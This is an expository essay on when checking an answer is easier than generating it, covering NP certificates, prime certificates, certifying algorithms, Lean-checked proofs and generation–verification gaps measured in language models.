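# Short certificates and when checking is easier than generating, from proofs to prose summaries

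## What it means to generate and to check

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much work a problem takes and how that work grows as the problem gets bigger. One of its central concerns is the difference between producing an answer and checking someone else's. This difference also matters well outside computer science, since people who hand work to employees, contractors or language models usually hope that checking the result will take less work than doing it themselves.

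Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than generating it. One example is colouring a map of 30 regions with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. The colours can be assigned in 3³⁰ ways, about 200 trillion. There are better methods than trying them all, but no known method is fast on every large map. A map of 30 regions has at most 84 pairs of neighbours, so someone who doesn't know how the colouring was found can check every pair in a minute or so.

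The stranger can also read a one-page summary of a 300-page report quickly, but still have no idea whether it is any good. They can't tell a wrong figure from a right one without finding the passage it came from, and nothing on the page shows whether the most important finding is missing. A minute is enough to check the coloured map but not the summary. One possible explanation is that the map contains compact and complete evidence of its own correctness, which complexity theorists call a certificate, and the summary does not.

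A *generator* is a person, program or model that produces an answer to a task, and a *checker* is one that decides whether a given answer is correct. The term for a checker in much of the literature is "verifier".

### Problems and running times

Theorists state most of their results for *yes-or-no problems*, such as whether three colours are enough for a map. The matching *search problem* is to find the colouring itself. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official statement of a million-dollar prize question, explains that results about yes-or-no problems often apply to search because, for many hard problems, a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question gives a fast way to find a solution. For example, if a program can only tell whether a partly filled Sudoku grid can still be completed, a solver can use it to fill the grid. The solver writes a 1 in the first blank square and runs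 the program. If the answer is no, the solver tries a 2, and so on until the answer is yes, then moves to the next square.

The trick does not always work. A computer can quickly decide whether a number with hundreds of digits is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller numbers. Finding those numbers is the factoring problem, and Cook notes that theorists think it unlikely that an ordinary computer can solve it quickly in general.

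"Quickly" here means in *polynomial time*. For each input length *n*, let T(*n*) be the most steps a program takes on any input of that length. This is the program's *worst-case* running time. The program runs in polynomial time if some fixed number *k* satisfies T(*n*) ≤ *n*ᵏ + *k* for every *n*. Checking a coloured map takes polynomial time, since doubling the number of regions roughly doubles the number of borders, but listing all the colourings does not, since each extra region triples the list. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares gaps of this size to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

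The definition is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes how the running time grows as inputs get longer without limit. It doesn't limit the running time at any particular length. A program that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but would never finish even at *n* = 10. Conversely, Aaronson gives the example of an exponential-time program that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which would beat one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps until the input reached roughly 30 trillion symbols. Theorists accept the definition anyway because such cases are rare. In practice, the programs that run in polynomial time have mostly been the ones fast enough to use.

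An asymptotic result is about an infinite family of inputs, so it doesn't apply to ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku, which comes in one size, or to one particular 300-page report. A worst-case result is about the hardest input of each length, which may be very different from the inputs people actually have. Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer (1976) pointed to methods that take exponential time in the worst case but run quickly on most practical problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2025) writes in *AI and Intro Theory* that he now teaches a proof of worst-case hardness as a reason to try other approaches, though textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

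### P, NP and coNP

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. One example is whether two colours are enough to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ. A program can colour any region red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on, starting again for each separate piece of the map. The first colour in each piece forces the rest, so two colours are enough unless two neighbours end up the same colour.

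*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. "Are three colours enough?" is in NP, and a valid colouring is the certificate. In Cook's formal version, a problem is in NP if there are a number *k* and a polynomial-time test R such that, for every input *w*,

the answer for *w* is "yes" ⇔ there is a *y* with |*y*| ≤ |*w*|ᵏ for which R(*w*, *y*) holds.

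Here |*w*| is the length of *w*, and *y* is the certificate. The bound on |*y*| keeps the certificate short, R keeps the checking fast, and the two-way arrow means that a certificate exists exactly when the answer is "yes". The definition does not require that anyone can find *y*.

*coNP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. One example is deciding whether a logical formula with 40 true-or-false variables is true for every setting of those variables. There are about a trillion settings, but a single one that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no". It is much less clear what could prove a "yes" as briefly.

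A small change to a question can make it much harder to answer. Kozen (1992), in *More NP-Complete Problems*, observes that deciding whether a flat map can be coloured is easy with two colours, hard with three, and trivial with four, because the four-colour theorem guarantees that four are always enough. Garey and colleagues proved that the three-colour question for maps is *NP-complete*, meaning that every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for solving it would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

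Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem unaided can ignore the certificate. Whether the two classes are equal is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Most theorists believe that they differ, and the belief is well supported. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, known as VP ≠ VNP, which concerns formulas built from addition and multiplication. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes that result as something the field had long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP. But nobody has proved that any problem in NP lacks a polynomial-time solution, so *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) overstates the case when it says that generating is "provably harder" than checking for many problems and traces this to P versus NP.

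### Three things that "checking" can mean

Arguments about whether checking is easier than generating often go wrong because the two sides have different jobs in mind.

One job is *judging a bare answer*. If someone says that three colours are enough for a certain map but doesn't give a colouring, checking the claim takes as much work as answering the question from scratch.

Another job is *judging an answer that comes with evidence*, as when the same person leaves the coloured map on the table. Goldreich (2012) uses this distinction in *Invitation to Complexity Theory*, where P holds the assertions that one can efficiently verify from scratch and NP holds those that one can efficiently verify with the help of a proof. The two jobs are easy to confuse because in a search problem the coloured map is both the answer and the evidence.

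Checking can also mean *choosing the better of two answers*. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that picking the right answer from a list is strictly easier than judging answers one at a time. Anyone who can judge each answer can pick the right one from a list, but someone who can pick may not be able to judge a lone answer, because picking relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right. Without that guarantee, the better of two summaries may still be bad. The options can also give away the answer. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a model trained to choose without seeing the questions was still right 83% of the time.

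A marker using an answer key has to trust the key, because a wrong key will get wrong answers accepted. Marking this way feels like checking with evidence, and the key makes it easy, often as easy as spotting a paraphrase. But a certificate can be checked without trusting whoever supplied it. Given a map colouring, for example, the checker can look at each border and see whether the regions on either side have different colours.

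### Faithful and adequate summaries

A summary can go wrong in two quite different ways. Here is a source of four sentences:

> The new footbridge opened in May. It cost £2 million, as planned. About 900 people a day used it over the summer. In September inspectors found cracks in two supports and closed it.

And here is a summary of two:

> The new footbridge opened in May and cost £2 million, as planned. About 900 people a day used it over the summer.

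A summary is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it. This summary is faithful. If it put the cost at £3 million, it would contain a *contradicted claim*, one that conflicts with a passage in the source. If it added that cyclists loved the bridge, it would contain an *unsupported claim*, since the source doesn't mention cyclists. Because faithfulness is defined relative to the source, the summary would still be faithful, though false, if the bridge really cost £3 million.

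A summary is *adequate* if it keeps what matters most in the source, given its purpose and length. This summary is inadequate for almost any reader because it omits that the bridge is shut, though it would serve an auditor who only wants to know whether the town kept to its budget. Rereading the two sentences won't reveal the omission. Checking for faithfulness won't either, since even a blank page is perfectly faithful.

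Neither property comes with a ready-made test R of the kind that the definition of NP requires. Cook notes that if P equalled NP, computers could find any reasonably short formal proof. They could similarly help design aircraft wings or compose music, but only to the extent that someone could find an efficient way to recognize a good result. Defining a good result can itself be hard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts the common finding that language models check more easily than they generate, but points out that a model that has to write the standard is generating again. Someone who lists what a summary of the 300-page report ought to contain is also generating, and has already done part of the work of writing the summary.

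### The generation–verification gap

Researchers who study language models use the term *generation–verification gap* for how much better a model judges answers than it generates them. The gap is defined under a stated measure because two measures are in common use, and they can give conflicting results for the same model.

One way to compare generating with checking is to measure a model's accuracy at each. Davidson and colleagues ask a model "What is the capital of France?" and also "Is Paris the capital of France?", along with versions of the second question that name a wrong city. *Hard2Verify* (2025) makes a similar comparison in mathematics, between the share of solution steps that a model gets right and the share that it judges correctly.

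The other measure asks what the judging is good for. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, let a model produce many answers, filter them by a model's verdicts, and see how much better the survivors are. If J(*f*) is the average score of the answers from generator *f*, and *f*[*g*] stands for those same answers after checker *g* has filtered them, the gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f*[*g*]) − J(*f*).

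When a model filters its own answers, *f* and *g* are the same.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. A model answers one hard question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then judges its own answers, accepting 30 of the 40 right ones and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. It judges 70 answers correctly (the 30 right ones it accepted and the 40 wrong ones it rejected), so the gap by the accuracy measure is 70% − 40% = 30 points. Only 30 of the 50 answers it accepted are right, or 60%, so the gap by the filtering measure is 60% − 40% = 20 points.

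A judge that rejects everything would be correct 60 times out of 100, which looks like a gap of 20 points even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues guard against this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more likely verdict. In the example, that leaves the original judge with 70 − 60 = 10 points of skill. The choice of wrong answers matters too, since it is easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". Filtering cannot improve the results of a model that gives the same answer all 100 times, however accurate its verdicts are. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible.

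Some researchers use the theory of P versus NP to predict a gap between generating and checking in language models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses it to choose a task, which is to find a round trip that visits every point of a graph once. The trained models judged proposed trips almost perfectly but could not produce a single valid one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the analogy to language-model tasks in general. It matches some tasks to P, some to NP, with missing context in the role of the certificate, and the rest to problems that have no efficient checker. The analogy is weaker for the NP group because false context can lead a checker to accept a wrong answer, which no proposed colouring can do in the graph-colouring problem.

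A gap between generating and checking can also arise without a certificate. Naming the capital of France requires no search through trillions of candidates, and "Paris" comes with no certificate, but a model may recognize the name and fail to recall it, much as people do. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat gaps in factual knowledge as separate from gaps in computation and in taste. So measuring a gap does not establish that a certificate explains it. Does the presence or absence of a short certificate explain where checking is easy, and does it predict what researchers measure in language models?

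## Short certificates and why they make checking cheap

The definition of NP lets a checker rely on a certificate from an untrusted source. Let *x* be the input, *w* a proposed certificate and V the polynomial-time checker. Then *x* is a "yes" instance exactly when V(*x*, *w*) accepts for some *w* of polynomial length. This equivalence consists of *completeness*, which means that V accepts at least one *w* if the answer is "yes", and *soundness*, which means that V rejects every *w* if the answer is "no".

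Soundness makes it unnecessary to trust the supplier, because V rejects every string offered for a false claim, even one from someone who has studied V in order to cheat. If a map needs four colours, for example, any attempt to colour it with three will fail the check because two neighbouring regions will share a colour. Completeness protects the honest supplier, because every true claim has some *w* that V accepts, though the supplier still has to find it.

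Rejecting a certificate proves much less than accepting one. An invalid three-colouring doesn't show that the map needs a fourth colour, because another three-colouring may be valid.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues show in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) why checking a bare "yes" or "no" takes about as much work as solving the problem. If a checker could judge bare answers much faster than any program could work them out, a program could quickly solve the problem by giving the checker both answers and seeing which one it accepted.

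### Finding a subset and checking one

The *subset sum* problem asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. If the list is 14, 23, 31, 47, 58, 66 and the target is 120, the answer is "yes", and the certificate is 23, 31, 66.

A list of 40 numbers has 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion, because each number is either in a subset or out of it. Checking whether a proposed subset adds up to the target takes at most 39 additions and one comparison.

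But comparing a trillion with 39 exaggerates the gap, because a program can do much better than trying every subset. It can split the list into two halves of 20 numbers, compute the sums of all 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets of each half, and sort one of the two lists of sums. Then, for each sum *s* in the other list, it looks for the target minus *s* in the sorted one. Each lookup takes about 20 comparisons, so the whole search takes tens of millions of steps, which is very little work for a laptop.

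The size of the gap therefore depends on the best available algorithm. Splitting the list still leaves a large gap. With 80 numbers, each half has 1.1 trillion sums, while checking takes at most 79 additions.

The problem is also easier when the numbers are small. If none of the 40 numbers is above 1,000, no subset adds up to more than 40,000. A program can go through the list once, recording which totals it can reach, in at most 40 × 40,000 = 1.6 million updates. The hard cases are long lists of numbers with many digits, and nobody has proved that even those require a slow search. Subset sum is NP-complete, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if P = NP.

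### What P ≠ NP would and would not imply

Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

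To prove P ≠ NP, someone would have to show that every efficient program, including every possible neural network, fails on a problem like this. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because the field has no good approach. On the same day, 3 December 2026, Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that the question was still open. Kakaes added that nobody yet knew whether the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP bear on it.

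A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no program solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on every input. It would not establish how long a search through 40 numbers takes, because the result is asymptotic, or how hard a typical list is, because the result is about the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on all the problems people care about. P = NP could also be true only through algorithms too slow for anyone to use, in which case finding a solution would still be harder in practice than checking one.

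The result would also cover only problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. P ≠ NP would mean that some of these problems are hard to solve, but it wouldn't mean that checking is easy for a new task, such as writing a good summary. Anyone who argues from P ≠ NP that checking is generally easier than generating is already assuming that checking is easy.

### Certificates for prime numbers

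The factors of a composite number are a certificate that it is composite. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, describes how Frank Cole presented such a certificate at a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society. Cole silently worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 193707721 × 761838257287, and the results matched. Finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

It is less obvious what anyone could write on the board to show that a number is prime. A list of failed divisions would be hopelessly long for a number with 300 digits. Pratt's certificates rely on a fact about remainders instead. A number *n* above 2 is prime exactly when there is some number *a* for which

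- *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, and
- *a*⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ*q* leaves a remainder other than 1, for every prime *q* that divides *n* − 1.

Under these conditions, the powers *a*, *a*², …, *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leave *n* − 1 different nonzero remainders when divided by *n*, and none shares a factor with *n* other than 1. There are only *n* − 1 nonzero remainders, so these include every number from 1 to *n* − 1. Since none of those numbers shares a factor with *n* other than 1, *n* is prime.

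A certificate therefore has to supply *a* and the primes *q*. A sceptic may object that the numbers listed as primes might not be prime, as the blog post *m127 certificate* imagines a friend doing. The objection is a good one. Someone who got away with calling 14 a prime could "prove" that 15 is prime using *a* = 4, since 4¹⁴ leaves remainder 1 and 4¹ leaves remainder 4. So each *q* needs its own certificate, and so do the primes in that certificate, all the way down to 2. Here is the full chain for 47:

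| *n* | *a* | *n* − 1 | Remainder of *a*ⁿ⁻¹ | Remainders that must not be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 2 × 23 | 1 | 5²³ → 46, 5² → 25 |
| 23 | 5 | 2 × 11 | 1 | 5¹¹ → 22, 5² → 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 × 5 | 1 | 2⁵ → 10, 2² → 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 2² → 4 |

The chain stays short because the primes at each level are much smaller than the number above them. Pratt proved that a prime *n* needs at most 4 log₂ *n* lines in a slightly more detailed format, or about 4,000 lines for a 300-digit prime. Repeated squaring makes the large powers manageable. For example, *a*¹⁰²⁴ takes ten squarings, and the checker keeps only the remainder after each one. The whole check takes at most about 6(log₂ *n*)² multiplications, or about six million for a 300-digit prime, which a computer can do easily.

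Pratt also proved that every prime has such a certificate (completeness) and that no other number does (soundness). *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) gives computer-checkable proofs of both results and of a bound on the certificates' length.

The supplier does most of the computation. Pratt compares the supplier to a salesman who works overtime on a short sales pitch, which is worthwhile when there are many customers. Making the certificate can take a great deal of work because it requires factoring *n* − 1. For that reason, PlanetMath's *Pratt certificate* describes the method as generally used only for small numbers. *Pratt Primality Certificates* (2023) describes a later, elliptic-curve certificate that has the same recursive structure and works better for large numbers.

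Finding a certificate can be harder than finding the answer. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena discovered a test that decides whether any number is prime in polynomial time without a certificate, which put the problem in P. Every prime has a short Pratt certificate, but no known method on an ordinary computer can always find one in polynomial time.

### Programs that supply their own evidence

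In 1991 the programming library LEDA gained a test for whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent its developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the test had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug. According to McConnell and colleagues, the algorithm was correct, but the code had a mistake. Users had accepted the answer "non-planar" without evidence partly because they knew the algorithm was correct.

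Mehlhorn and Näher decided that programs should give evidence for their answers. The new planarity test returned a description of a drawing if the graph was planar, and otherwise identified a part that can't be drawn without crossings. An algorithm that returns such evidence with each answer is called a *certifying algorithm*. A separate program then checks the answer against the input and the evidence.

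A small example is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. An ordinary program returns 21. A certifying one also returns two multipliers, −3 and 7. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that

−3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21.

The user needs to understand only soundness, which here takes one sentence to explain. Completeness, the fact that suitable multipliers always exist, can be hard to prove, but that is the programmer's concern. McConnell and colleagues make the same point about planarity. A short argument shows that a graph containing one of the forbidden subgraphs is non-planar, but showing that every non-planar graph contains one takes a famous theorem.

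The extra time needed to produce and check a certificate varies a lot. For some problems, such as finding the largest possible flow through a network, the best known algorithms already produce one, and checking it adds almost no time. For planarity testing, certifying makes the program between two and ten times slower. In 2010, the best certifying method for deciding whether a graph stays in one piece when any two of its points are removed took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while ordinary methods took time proportional to the size itself. A later certifying algorithm also takes time proportional to the size.

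Designers can also shift work between producing a proof and checking it. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes this shift in programs that solve logical formulas. The early proofs from these programs were very easy to check but hard to produce, while most modern ones are easy to produce and harder to check.

The user now has to trust the checker rather than the program that produced the answer, and the checker is usually much smaller. In LEDA, the code for matching up points in a graph is 280 lines long and its checker is 26. The code for testing planarity is 900 lines long and its checker is 130. A wrong answer gets through only if the checker also fails. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) reports that users found no error in LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*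 (2013) gives a method for proving the checkers correct.

### Formal proofs and the Riemann hypothesis

A *formal proof* spells out every step of an argument in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean as the most popular system among mathematicians for writing and checking such proofs. In the terms used above, the theorem's statement is *x*, the proof is *w*, and the program that checks each step, called the *kernel*, is V.

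The match with NP is inexact because NP requires certificates whose length is polynomial in the length of the input, and a brief statement may have no proof that short. The question "does this statement have a proof of at most *n* symbols?" does fit, provided the checker's time can grow with *n*.

Writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its systems had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

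On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it. But Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported results from several checkers the same day. One checked the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

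A certificate of 17 million lines is short only compared with the search, which in this case had occupied mathematicians for 167 years. A certificate's length also depends on which proof someone finds. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the next day that it proves exactly the same statements.

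A general proof can even be shorter than a check of particular cases. The hypothesis is about the location of infinitely many points. An earlier project used Lean to confirm it only up to a height of 10⁸, which covers finitely many of them. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), that check took 240 million lines, including blank lines and documentation, and 240,000 processor hours.

Readers could accept the result without trusting Alpöge or Claude, but the checkers had to be sound. V is sound by definition, but a real kernel is a program that may have bugs, and Lean's had one earlier in the year. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore relies on several independently written checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers also worked from an inert export, so malicious code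 in the original files could not interfere.

The certificate does much less to help people understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

A machine check also can't show whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook, though the definition of ζ must also be right. Both the statement and the definition come from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the statement carefully.

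Other statements need more care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems in it that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

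Sometimes checking the statement alone takes a lot of work. The company Axiom Math has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

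## When generating is easier than checking

Sudoku grids, map colourings and formal proofs are much easier to check than to find, and people often treat them as examples of a general rule. The usual argument for the rule goes like this:

1. Problems in NP are easier to check than to solve.
2. Most tasks resemble problems in NP.
3. So checking is generally easier than generating.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, come close to making this argument. They describe a widespread belief that generation is harder than verification, and add that problems with this gap must exist if P ≠ NP. They then suggest that creative writing has a similar gap, because a writer, unlike a judge, has to search a vast space of possible stories. But they treat that gap as a hypothesis and test it, a step missing from the three-line argument.

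### How much follows from P and NP

Only some problems in NP are easier to check than to solve. Checking a solution to a problem in P may take as much work as finding one, and even for NP-complete problems the gap depends on P ≠ NP.

A weaker claim holds without any assumption about P and NP. If the supplier of an answer to any yes-or-no question can attach whatever evidence makes checking easiest, checking the answer never has to take more work than finding it, because the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer alone. So generating can be easier than checking only if the two tasks differ in some other way. Typically, the generator makes an object with a certain property, while the checker has to decide whether an object that someone else chose has that property.

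P ≠ NP does not support the claim that most tasks resemble problems in NP, because it concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Everyday examples do support the claim, though with a similar bias. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, and a customer can tell that an app is useful without being able to program. But people see many such examples because work that customers can judge is easier to buy and sell. These checks are also easy partly because nobody expects them to catch everything. A reviewer who had to guarantee that a paper contained no mistakes would need much longer. Whether a partial check is good enough depends on the job. A one-in-ten chance of getting caught may deter a fraudster, but an inspection with a one-in-ten chance of finding a fatal flaw is not enough to show that an aircraft is safe.

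In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei places tasks on a spectrum by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. At one end are crosswords, which take a long time to solve and almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in the middle, because checking the sum takes about as long as computing it. At the other end are tasks such as writing an essay, where checking all the facts may take longer than the writing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

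Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, because engineers need years to write it but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so a task's place on the spectrum depends on what the checker has to judge.

Nobody has counted how many tasks lie in each part of the spectrum, and the tasks that AI researchers measure are a skewed sample. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have agreed answers that are quick to check, and that benchmarks without such answers would struggle to become popular.

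### Programs that halt

A program *halts* if it eventually stops. It is easy to write one that does, such as a single line that prints "hello". But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it halts.

To see why, suppose that such a program exists and call it H. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code. D loops for ever if H reports that D halts, and halts if H reports that D runs for ever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

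The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but anyone can confirm that a particular program halts by running it until it stops. The number of steps it took can then serve as a certificate, since a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. But no computable formula based on a program's length limits how long it can run before halting, so a checker watching a program that is still running has no general way to tell whether to give up.

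Still, checkers rarely have to judge every possible answer, because they can reject the ones that are hard to check. If a customer asks a carpenter for a plank longer than two metres, anyone can see that a three-metre plank is long enough. It would take a laboratory to decide whether a plank of 2.0000001 metres qualifies, but the customer could ask for a longer one instead. Similarly, someone checking whether programs halt can accept only those without loops or recursion (code that calls itself), which all halt, and send back the rest. Many websites treat comments this way. It is hard to tell whether HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so they make users write in a simpler notation that can do less damage.

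A checker like this is sound but not complete, because it rejects many programs that do halt. This trade-off is worthwhile if the programs it accepts are good enough for the job. But most useful programs contain loops, so the programmer may also have to supply evidence that a loop ends, such as a counter that goes down by one on each pass and stops the loop at zero.

How hard it is to check whether a program halts also depends on who picks the program. A programmer who wants a program that halts will usually write one that obviously does. Someone who wants to make checking hard could write one that goes through the even numbers from 4 up and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. This program is a few lines long, but it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. Turing's D is also hard by design, since it is built so that H fails on it.

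The halting problem is therefore a poor reason to refuse work from a cooperative supplier, but a better reason to worry about one who wants the check to fail. Such a supplier would send a program that seems obviously right but isn't, since the checker would respond to a baffling one by asking for another. People disagree about how often this would work, and the evidence is hard to interpret. Checkers don't know which flaws they have missed, so the scarcity of known examples doesn't show that missed flaws are rare. One way around this is to plant flaws in software and measure how long reviewers take to find them. If a reviewer doubts that a flaw is real, someone can run an attack that exploits it.

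Hard cases can also arise without malice. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but there is no publicly known fast way for an ordinary computer to recognize that the result is a product of exactly two primes. Whoever multiplied them can solve this by handing over the primes. Similarly, if a fast generator uses random choices and is always right, those choices can serve as a certificate. A checker who knows the generator is always right can rerun it with the same choices and compare the answers.

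How much of the popular argument holds therefore depends on the supplier. If the supplier used a reliable method and shares the record of how it went, checking need not take much more work than generating did. Without that record, checking can be far harder, and the checker's best option may be to ask for a different answer.

### Random strings

Sometimes a generator produces an answer that is almost certainly right but no evidence for it. If you toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as 0s and 1s, the string is almost certainly *incompressible*, meaning that no program shorter than 980 bits prints it. There are fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs that short, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a million of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings has such a program.

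But no algorithm can confirm in general that a string is incompressible, even with a certificate. Suppose a reliable checker could do so for strings of any length. A program could then try every string with every possible certificate until the checker confirms that some string has no program shorter than a billion bits, and print that string. If the checker's code is of ordinary size, the whole program is far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts what the checker confirmed. So for every reliable checker, there is some length L such that it can't confirm that any string has no program shorter than L.

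A record of the coin tosses doesn't help, because the record is the string itself. Someone who wrote down 1,000 zeros could claim to have tossed them.

### How many answers are acceptable

Generating an incompressible string is easy because almost all strings are incompressible. Chandak and colleagues compare generating and checking more generally, based on the share of possible answers that are correct.

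If a question has exactly one correct answer, checking an answer takes no more work than generating the correct one and comparing the two. Generating may be much harder than checking, because someone who can only check may have to try possible answers one by one.

If there are many correct answers, an answer can differ from the generator's and still be right, so comparing the two no longer settles the matter. Meanwhile generating gets easier. Let S be the set of possible answers and A the set of correct ones. Someone who draws answers at random until a checker accepts one will need

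|S| / |A|

draws on average. That is ten draws if a tenth of the answers are correct, but about a trillion if the only correct answer is one of the 2⁴⁰ subsets of a list of 40 numbers. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, since a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be hard to trace.

Few generators draw at random from all possible strings, so in practice the ease of generating depends on the share of a generator's own answers that are acceptable. Almost no string of letters is a decent summary of a 300-page report, but a competent writer may produce one on the first attempt.

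Having many correct answers doesn't in itself make checking hard. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit shows which.

Two of the paper's claims about complexity are too strong. The first is that if P ≠ NP, generating is harder than checking whenever there is a single correct answer. Nobody has proved this. As far as anyone knows, every problem with a unique, easily checked solution could be easy to solve even if P ≠ NP.

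The other claim is about graphs, which are points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. It's easy to produce two graphs that are not isomorphic, for example by giving them different numbers of lines. Chandak and colleagues say that checking whether an arbitrary pair is non-isomorphic is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and that checking whether a pair is isomorphic is also NP-hard. Neither is known to be true. In 2015 László Babai announced a method for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic that is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential. If the problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a method of that kind, which most theorists doubt. The example still works if we claim only that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every pair.

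### Grammars

A *formal grammar* is a set of rules for building strings. One rule might turn "sentence" into "noun phrase, verb", and another might turn "noun phrase" into "the dog". *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) compares the work of producing a string with the work of recognizing one.

A program generates a string from a grammar by applying rules until only words remain, with one step for each rule it applies. To recognize a string, it has to work out which rules could have produced it. For *context-free* grammars, where each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it, a standard method does this in time proportional to the cube of the string's length. For the most general grammars, no algorithm can correctly decide for every string whether the grammar produces it.

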